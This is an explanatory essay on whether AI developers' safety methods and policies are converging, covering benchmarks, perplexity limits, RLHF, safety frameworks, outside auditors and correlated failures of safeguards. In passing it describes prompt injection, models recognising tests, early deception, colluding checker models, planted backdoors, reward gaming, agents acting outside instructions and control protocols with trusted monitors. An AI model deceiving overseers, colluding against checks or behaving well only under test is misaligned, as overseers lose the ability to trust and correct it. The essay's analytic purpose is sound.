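Lotfi and colleagues worry less about false winners than about losing ideas that would have become useful later. They borrow the biological term exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another. Bones in the jaws of early animals, for example, became part of the mammalian ear. Ideas can also become useful in new ways if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. They argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" because researchers abandon work whose value does not show up in current scores.

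They describe how an established method has a head start: it has years of tuning, software and computing equipment behind it, and a new method must recreate much of this before it can compete on equal terms. Researchers had tried translating languages with neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods led the benchmarks until about 2014. The LSTM, a type of neural network also from 1997, attracted little notice for years while support vector machines were popular. Voice assistants later used it, and it contributed to the work that led to today's language models.

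Copying benchmark winners should do more harm in safety than in capabilities, according to Lotfi and colleagues, because capability benchmarks relied on answers that nobody had to negotiate, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. People disagree about what it means for a system to be aligned with human values, and researchers have proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. A safety score may therefore measure whichever definition caught on first, and developers who train towards that score could become more alike without becoming safer.

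Lotfi and colleagues draw this contrast too sharply. Whether a model gave a tester working instructions for a weapon, or deleted a file it was told to keep, is as much a matter of fact as the bird. The difficulty with such failures is that the worst ones are rare, so a test may miss them. The argument is more convincing about what people should count as acceptable behaviour, and about interpretability, where researchers haven't agreed on what a good explanation of a model would be.

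One objection is that benchmarks have worked very well, producing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and modern language models. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks could only select from ideas that others had kept developing. A few researchers kept working on neural networks through two long periods when the approach was unfashionable and poorly funded. Lotfi and colleagues add that if capabilities and safety are different kinds of problem, success with capabilities is no evidence of success with safety.

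The second part of this reply is stronger. The first overlooks that Minsky and Papert's book sidelined neural networks when the field had no benchmarks. Contests later brought both hidden Markov models and neural networks back into favour. Benchmarks seem to help revive a neglected idea once it can win but do little to support it before then, so the work needs other funding in the meantime.

Critics also object that nobody can observe an invention that never happened, so no evidence could disprove the claim that ideas are being lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot name those ideas, but they compare themselves to conservationists, who protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also point to the stagnating diversity of research topics as a measurable loss.

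The comparison holds only in part, because extinction is permanent but a published idea can be recovered later. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, appeared in a Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors in 1970, and other researchers popularised it for neural networks in 1986. A field does lose trained people, working software and practical experience. The paper's examples are also all ideas that survived, so they can't show how often good ideas are lost. Speech recognition adopted benchmarks before computer vision did, so researchers could get closer to an answer by checking whether forgotten papers in each field came back into use less often after that field adopted benchmarks.

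Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks and add other ways to succeed. Conferences would rank papers separately for novelty and for performance, accept the best from each list, and choose partly at random among papers of similar quality. Conferences would also treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an important idea. Funders would support work that has no competitive results yet. The paper cites Zollman's model in support.

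These measures would mostly preserve the range of research directions. They would do much less to preserve differences between developers, because conferences do not decide how OpenAI or Google trains its products.

### Limiting progress by a shared number

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a shared measure to hold developers back. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that all developers should report perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

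loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower scores. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the losses of OpenAI's own models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest.

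Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

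Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index.

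| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan infers that a limit that applied only to pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A model rewarded for results may get those rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. If Kaplan is right, the limit would make developers more alike in a risky respect because they would all face the same pressure, even if none of them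 copied a benchmark winner.

His figures show that developers can make large gains without better pretraining. But they include OpenAI models from a period when the company's pretraining had stalled, so they may understate what limiting pretraining would achieve now that its pretraining is improving again. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that post-training might be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour a limit, arguing that an incomplete brake is better than none and that developers could add others later.

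Perplexity is also easy to distort. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises a less contrived problem: Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second seems far closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this.

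Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said he was "responding in kind", a rare admission by one developer that it was following another. Anthropic copied a disclosure, which does not raise a developer's score on any benchmark.

Faisal reports that Kaplan suggests three measures instead of a single limit: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Developers would find it harder to get around all three measures in the same way. But if every developer had to pass the same test of its monitors, they would have a strong reason to adopt whichever kind of monitor passed it first.

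## What developers' safety research and policies show

AI developers have published safety research and policies for years, so anyone can check whether their methods have narrowed as step 2 predicts. RLHF fits the prediction fairly well, since it began as safety research and spread because it made models more useful. Few other methods have spread this way. Developers have adopted some protections that don't raise benchmark scores, and they haven't copied many of the strong policy commitments their rivals have published.

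### How RLHF became part of the winning formula

In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. The robot learned from about 900 answers, without anyone having to define a backflip in code. The researchers hoped people could use the method to train AI systems towards other goals that are hard to write down.

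Language models also need training such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF teaches it to answer. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) judge in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that the largest benefit companies get from such techniques is making their models more useful, although the techniques also help with reputation and regulation.

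RLHF puts safety and usefulness into a single score. The model that predicts raters' preferences gives each answer a number *r*, and training adjusts these numbers so that the chance of a rater preferring the first answer to the second is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

Under the formula RLHF uses to compare answers' scores, an answer that is two points ahead should win 88% of the time. Raters may prefer it because it is accurate, because it refuses to help with a crime or because it flatters them, and the formula treats these reasons alike. A company that copies RLHF for its usefulness therefore also gets a tool for safety training, but how much safety it gets depends on what it tells its raters to reward, so two developers that use RLHF can train their models to behave quite differently.

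Imitation explains only part of how RLHF spread. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later co-founded Anthropic, and other co-authors worked at DeepMind. All three leading developers therefore employed some of the method's inventors and did not need a rival's score to learn about it. Companies without such people probably learned more from the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. By 2025, RLHF was common and well established, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), and open-source projects were publishing data, code and training recipes for it.

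A company that had not trained its models for safety gained a safeguard by copying RLHF. The range of safety approaches narrowed only if RLHF also drew people and money away from other methods.

### Which approaches the leading developers published on

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80, assigned each to one approach, and judged how much each approach would also make the companies' products more useful.

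| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback, including RLHF, RLAIF and debate | 31 | Yes, greatly and soon for RLHF |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness: behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, in high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Perhaps, through lessons about capabilities |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | No, and it could limit products |
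| Honesty | 3 | Yes, greatly |
| Safety by design | 2 | Not soon |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms: building misbehaving models to study | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm when AI systems interact | 0 | Yes, as AI agents spread |
| Control: protections meant to work even against the model itself | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

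Human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. The Herfindahl index across all the papers was 0.24, about what it would be if the companies had divided them equally among four approaches.

Commercial value predicts the top of this table better than the rest. The companies wrote most about the approach with the quickest payoff and little about those that might limit their products. But Delaney and colleagues say honesty would be extremely valuable to the companies, which published only three papers on it. They also point out that companies may keep valuable results secret, so a shortage of papers doesn't necessarily mean a method has little commercial value. This makes the commercial explanation hard to disprove.

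Interpretability does not fit well either, since its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers in one passage, although they count 19 elsewhere. They suggest that the company's values and history may explain its large share better than general business incentives do. The combined figures therefore make the three companies look more alike than they were.

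Some methods may have failed to spread because they did not work well enough, regardless of their safety tax. In one experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, unlearning had a low safety tax: it cut a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and hacking almost to the level of guessing, with little loss of general ability. But Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update cites research showing that people who can download a model can reverse such unlearning by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

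The figure of zero for multi-agent safety is too low. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the search missed its papers, partly because of their titles and the first author's employer. A single count also can't show whether the range of approaches was shrinking.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a later and much larger count covering the whole field, classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability made up 35%, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 19%, and alignment training 18%. Together they make up 72%, close to the 75% for the top three approaches in the earlier count. The two counts differ too much in their categories and authors for the similarity to mean much, but neither suggests that research is spread evenly.

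*Whose Safety?* found that just 1.3% of the field's papers were about control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Yet dangerous capabilities are the main subject of developers' safety frameworks, and OpenAI has recently invited outsiders to look for deception by its models. The number of papers on a topic is evidently a poor guide to what companies do about it.

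### Money for neglected approaches

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain neglected unless governments, charities or universities paid for them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had already put £59 million into safety by design through Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below a set level. That is a large sum for the subject, but less than half a percent of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI research in 2022, by Koch and Peterson's figures.

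The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, supports work relevant to multi-agent safety, and senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on its board in 2024. Other funding has not lasted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading centre for the mathematical theory of agents, moved away from that work because it no longer expected significant results in time.

Work on control suggests that outside research can reach developers even when it starts without commercial backing. The paper that named the approach came from Redwood Research, a non-profit. One of its proposals uses a weaker, trusted model to check code that a stronger model wrote and might be trying to sabotage. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI had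 worked with the evaluation group METR on a stress test of its monitoring by late 2026. Developers probably had a practical reason for the change, because they now run many AI agents internally and some have acted outside their instructions.

### Methods in use at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

All three leading developers use several layers of protection, some of which do not improve benchmark scores. In 2025, each company found that its tests could not rule out new models helping someone build biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues' update reports that all three responded with stronger security, more controls on use and real-time monitoring. They could have adopted these measures without copying each other, because they faced the same danger and had similar test results.

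The companies still differ in what they emphasise. OpenAI uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system poses an acceptable risk. Part of its argument for safety is that monitors could detect a model's plans from its reasoning. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, has invested heavily in interpretability, and developed the method of training with a constitution. Google DeepMind has a team that studies games and interactions between many agents. Its safety framework covers harmful manipulation of people, which many developers leave out.

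Some of these differences are shrinking because companies are adding methods. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, would examine the internal workings of its models during training. Interpretability was once more of an Anthropic speciality. If OpenAI keeps its other safeguards, it gains a layer of protection as it becomes more like Anthropic, just as developers A, B and C became more alike when they pooled their methods.

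### Twelve safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to compare than research programmes, because companies publish them as formal commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then took a weighted average for each company. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last at 8%.

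They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best company | All the best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
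| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column measures difference as well as quality. Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. If one gets 60% and 0% and the other gets 0% and 60%, each averages 30%, but their best commitments combined would score 60%. If both had scored 30% on each criterion, combining them would still give 30%. The gap between Anthropic's 34% and the combined 54% therefore shows that companies are strong on different criteria and have not converged on the best framework, even though it is public.

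The gap is widest in governance, where copying should be easiest. Appointing a senior executive responsible for risk requires no scientific breakthrough, but only Anthropic described such a position in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. These commitments are a safety tax because they give someone the power to slow the company down, and they don't improve a model's rank.

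The frameworks share some weaknesses. Nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk, mostly chosen from weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. None has a proper process for finding risks it hasn't thought of, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Because of these shared weaknesses, a company that copied all the best commitments would still score far below 100%.

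Some similarities look like borrowing. OpenAI and Meta use very similar criteria for deciding which risks to include, and both ask whether a harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". They are unlikely to have chosen such unusual words independently. One may have taken them from the other, or both may have used the same outside source.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, whether or not they kept to it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework called for. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores. They scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

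### Clauses about competitors

Several companies measure the risk from their models relative to what competitors are doing. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

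A company with a clause like this states in advance that its safeguards may follow those of others, which is the kind of influence Manski's β measures. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. For example, three companies might each allow themselves 10% more risk than their riskiest rival, because such a small increase hardly seems to matter. If they revised their policies in turn, the permitted risk would rise by 10% with each revision and reach 2.6 times its original level after ten, without any company breaking its own rule.

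OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would stop that spiral if the company kept it, though its safeguards could still fall to just above those of the weakest rival. Companies have a serious reason to want some flexibility, because in the race model a careful firm competing with a careless one earned nothing, and the careless firm still built the system. But rivals may disagree about whose safeguards are weaker, and each has a commercial interest in deciding that another company moved first.

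A company can also weaken a policy without citing a rival. xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

### Separating law from imitation

DiMaggio and Powell's three processes all probably contributed to the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. No law required these policies, so imitation, one of the three processes, is a plausible explanation, but the companies also faced similar questions from governments and the public.

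Governments then pushed harder. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks, and many did so around the next summit, in February 2025. The EU had not yet finished its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California had not yet passed SB 53, its law on advanced AI. Those rules therefore can't explain why many of the frameworks first appeared, unless companies were anticipating them.

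The summit promise put little pressure on companies because nobody could enforce it. Six companies that made it, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. DeepSeek competes on the same benchmarks as the American developers and had shared its method for training reasoning models. Competition over scores was evidently not enough to spread safety policies.

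The newer rules should make frameworks more alike, but in different ways. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets specified criteria. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, lawyers may advise it to promise little, and copying a rival's strongest commitment increases the risk of a fine. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its existing voluntary policy because that policy was more comprehensive.

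Comparing the passages that the law requires with voluntary commitments can help separate coercion from imitation. If only the required passages become more alike, the law is the likely cause. If companies also adopt one another's voluntary commitments, especially in distinctive wording, copying is more likely.

Normative pressure comes from people and organisations that work across companies. Jan Leike, another author of the 2017 RLHF paper, worked at DeepMind, helped lead a safety team at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Developers also use many of the same outside testers. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Such testers can spread good practices between developers independently of benchmark rankings.

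### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own staff have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with the same promise on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz. This is unusually clear evidence that one developer was following another, and no benchmark was involved.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement that included independent audits, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. From then on, imitation and government pressure pushed developers in the same direction. OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the White House agreement and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

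Anthropic's arrangement began in October. The company explains its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Dmytro Sizov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six people from METR with employee-like access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
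| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Specific questions agreed with each organisation |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Materials needed for each assessment |
| Control over publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories set in advance | May request redaction of confidential information |

The practice changed as it spread. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, they can publish what they learn from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Transluce's *Announcing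 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Two companies can therefore both report using embedded assessors but mean different things, so someone who counted only those reports would overestimate how similar the companies had become.

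The first results from Anthropic suggest that an assessor can publicly disagree with the company that hosts it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

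In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its fear that rivals will copy its capabilities therefore limits what outsiders, including those rivals, can learn about its safety.

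METR now works inside both companies. It can apply lessons from one to the other where confidentiality allows, but it may also overlook the same dangers at both. The other three organisations at OpenAI reduce this problem there if they look for different things.

The White House has since set deadlines for the practice. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies, with SpaceX now representing its subsidiary xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary. If Google and Meta bring in auditors before the deadline, it will be very hard to tell whether they were following Anthropic or the government.

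### Benchmarks for safety

Developers could also copy a safety method because it wins on a safety benchmark, but only if the benchmark measures something other than general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and others compared the scores of dozens of models on safety and capability benchmarks. They combined the capability scores into the single weighted average that captured most of the variation between models, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it.

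Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.9. A developer could climb this safety ranking just by making its models more capable, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and others called this safetywashing and recommended benchmarks on which greater capability does not automatically improve the score.

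A safetywashed benchmark is unlikely to make developers converge on one safety method, because they can do well on it without using any. It may instead encourage them to copy whatever improves capabilities. On a benchmark that meets Ren and others' standard, a safety method can win and be copied. Better safety benchmarks could therefore make developers' safety approaches more alike, which would be good or bad depending on whether the winning method also works outside the test.

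Developers already report comparable results on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. According to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update, developers' own reports show that attackers' success rates fell slightly across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time. The published rates don't show which defences produced the improvement or whether rivals copied them.

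Safety scores have since become harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues noted in the 2026 edition that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A method could then spread because it makes models behave well when they recognise a test. *Whose Safety?* found that 94% of safety papers used automated measures, while only 0.8% drew on systems in actual use.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that outside assessors try to verify or disprove them. Developers with different methods could make different claims, so this approach allows more variety than ranking developers by a fixed score.

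Developers can also write tests for one another. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, each running its own safety tests on the other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests. A developer facing unfamiliar tests from several rivals has no single score to aim for, but the public then finds it harder to tell which model is safest.

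## Whether similar safety methods fail together

Leading developers share some safety methods, especially RLHF, but still differ on others. Step 3 of the argument is that sharing a method makes different protections fail at the same time, which would leave the field exposed. The most useful studies count how often several programs or models all fail at the same task. Many others count something else, such as how often each model fails on its own, which is weak evidence of how often models fail together.

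### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two protections each fail with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if one protection's failure says nothing about the other's and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both fail at once is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both protections fail if their failures are independent, and the second is the chance added by correlation. The results below assume that each protection fails 10% of the time.

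| Correlation (*r*) | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the failures of two protections are perfectly correlated, the second protection adds nothing. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example with ten protections, each failing 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated.

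Two protections can tend to fail on the same requests even if neither affects the other. Suppose each fails on 5% of routine requests, which make up 90% of the total, and on 55% of the unusual requests that make up the rest. Each then fails on 10% of all requests. If their failures are independent within each group, both fail on 3.25% of all requests, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall. A shared failure mode is a condition, such as an unusual request in this example, that makes both protections likely to fail.

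Even a weak correlation between failures can greatly raise the chance that two reliable protections fail together. If each fails 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 1.9%. If each fails only once in 1,000 cases, the same correlation raises that chance from one in a million to about one in 10,000, roughly a hundredfold increase.

The formula applies to two layers inside one system, where harm gets through if both fail, and to two developers' systems, where the same event defeats both. Whether simultaneous failures at two companies are worse than the same number of scattered ones is a separate question. Similar failure rates don't establish step 3, because two protections that each fail 10% of the time could fail together in 10% of cases or in none.

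### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai tried to identify which conditions would defeat several safety methods at once. They rated seven methods: RLHF, RLAIF, debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI, weak-to-strong training and iterated amplification. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to solve, developers train those systems to match the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

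One of their seven failure modes is a safety tax so high that developers won't pay it. The other six are:

- **Capability gains:** models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against the check.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways.
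- **Hard checking:** judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in situations like those in training but dangerously elsewhere.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai rate the method as vulnerable.

| Method | Safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
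|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

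RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same ratings across failure modes, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, since its feedback comes directly from people. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the fact that all three methods build on the standard training recipe and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. All three also have a low safety tax, so the methods that overlap most are also those that spread most easily.

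The count may slightly overstate the overlap, because the column for capability gains combines two conditions. RLHF is at risk of failing once models are so capable that people can't judge their answers, however gradually the models got there. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are at risk if one generation of models is so far ahead of the last that the older model can't supervise the newer one. If models reached superhuman ability slowly, RLHF might therefore fail while the other two still worked.

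Bad generalisation is the only condition that could defeat both debate and representation engineering. If debate works as intended, each model has a reason to expose the other's lies, so debate could reveal a deceptive model. Representation engineering is applied after a model has acquired its abilities, and a model that is already deceptive might fool it. But it does not need a human judge who can follow an argument or a second model that might collude, and it could target the internal patterns that accompany emergent misalignment. In all, representation engineering can work under four of the conditions that could defeat debate, and debate can work when a model becomes deceptive early.

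So far, this combination is good only in theory. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general-purpose system that uses debate. Debate also assumes a model learns its abilities and aims in the same process, but today's developers give a model most of its abilities in pretraining.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings are their own judgement. Some rest on little evidence. For example, they rate RLAIF as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because it resembles RLHF, without knowing whether the OpenAI models in the original experiment had been through RLAIF. Their ratings also conflict with their text in the same three places in both the 2025 preprint and the 2026 published version.

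| Method and failure mode | Ratings table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification: early deception and collusion | Not vulnerable | May be vulnerable to both |
| Scientist AI: capability gains | Unclear | Vulnerable |
| Representation engineering: bad generalisation | Vulnerable | Vulnerable in one passage, not vulnerable in another |

The conflict over iterated amplification matters most, because Dung and Mai recommend iterated amplification and Scientist AI as the methods with the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two failure modes according to the table, the same number as representation engineering, but may have four according to the text. None of the conflicts affects the five failure modes that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share.

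Nobody can calculate *r* from these ratings, either. They identify shared failure modes but don't measure how likely early deception is or how often it would defeat RLHF. They also cover only methods that shape the model itself. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other safeguards around a finished model, which they consider promising because they work so differently. Leading developers use several such safeguards, so their full set-ups probably overlap less than the top three rows do.

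Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which several training methods failed together. In 2024, Hubinger and others studied models with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. RLHF, further training on examples of good behaviour, and training against hostile inputs did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when combined as layers in the same system. The researchers had planted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often something similar arises by accident.

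### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have faced the same problem. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions together and accepts the majority's answer. With three versions, one team's mistake does no damage as long as the other two programs get that case right.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 versions of one program, each written separately from the same specification. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence was false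 for this problem.

Their experiment measured failures that happened on the same occasions, the subject of step 3. It also suggests that developers could share weaknesses even if they never copied one another. The programmers worked separately but from the same specification, and some inputs were probably difficult for all of them. AI developers likewise draw on similar data, hardware and published research, so giving safety work to different teams does not guarantee different failures.

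The result applies to one program, and supporters of N-version programming disputed it. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. Extra versions can still help when their failures are correlated. In the earlier example, a second protection with a correlation of 0.5 cut the failure rate from 10% to 5.5%, while an independent one would have cut it to 1%.

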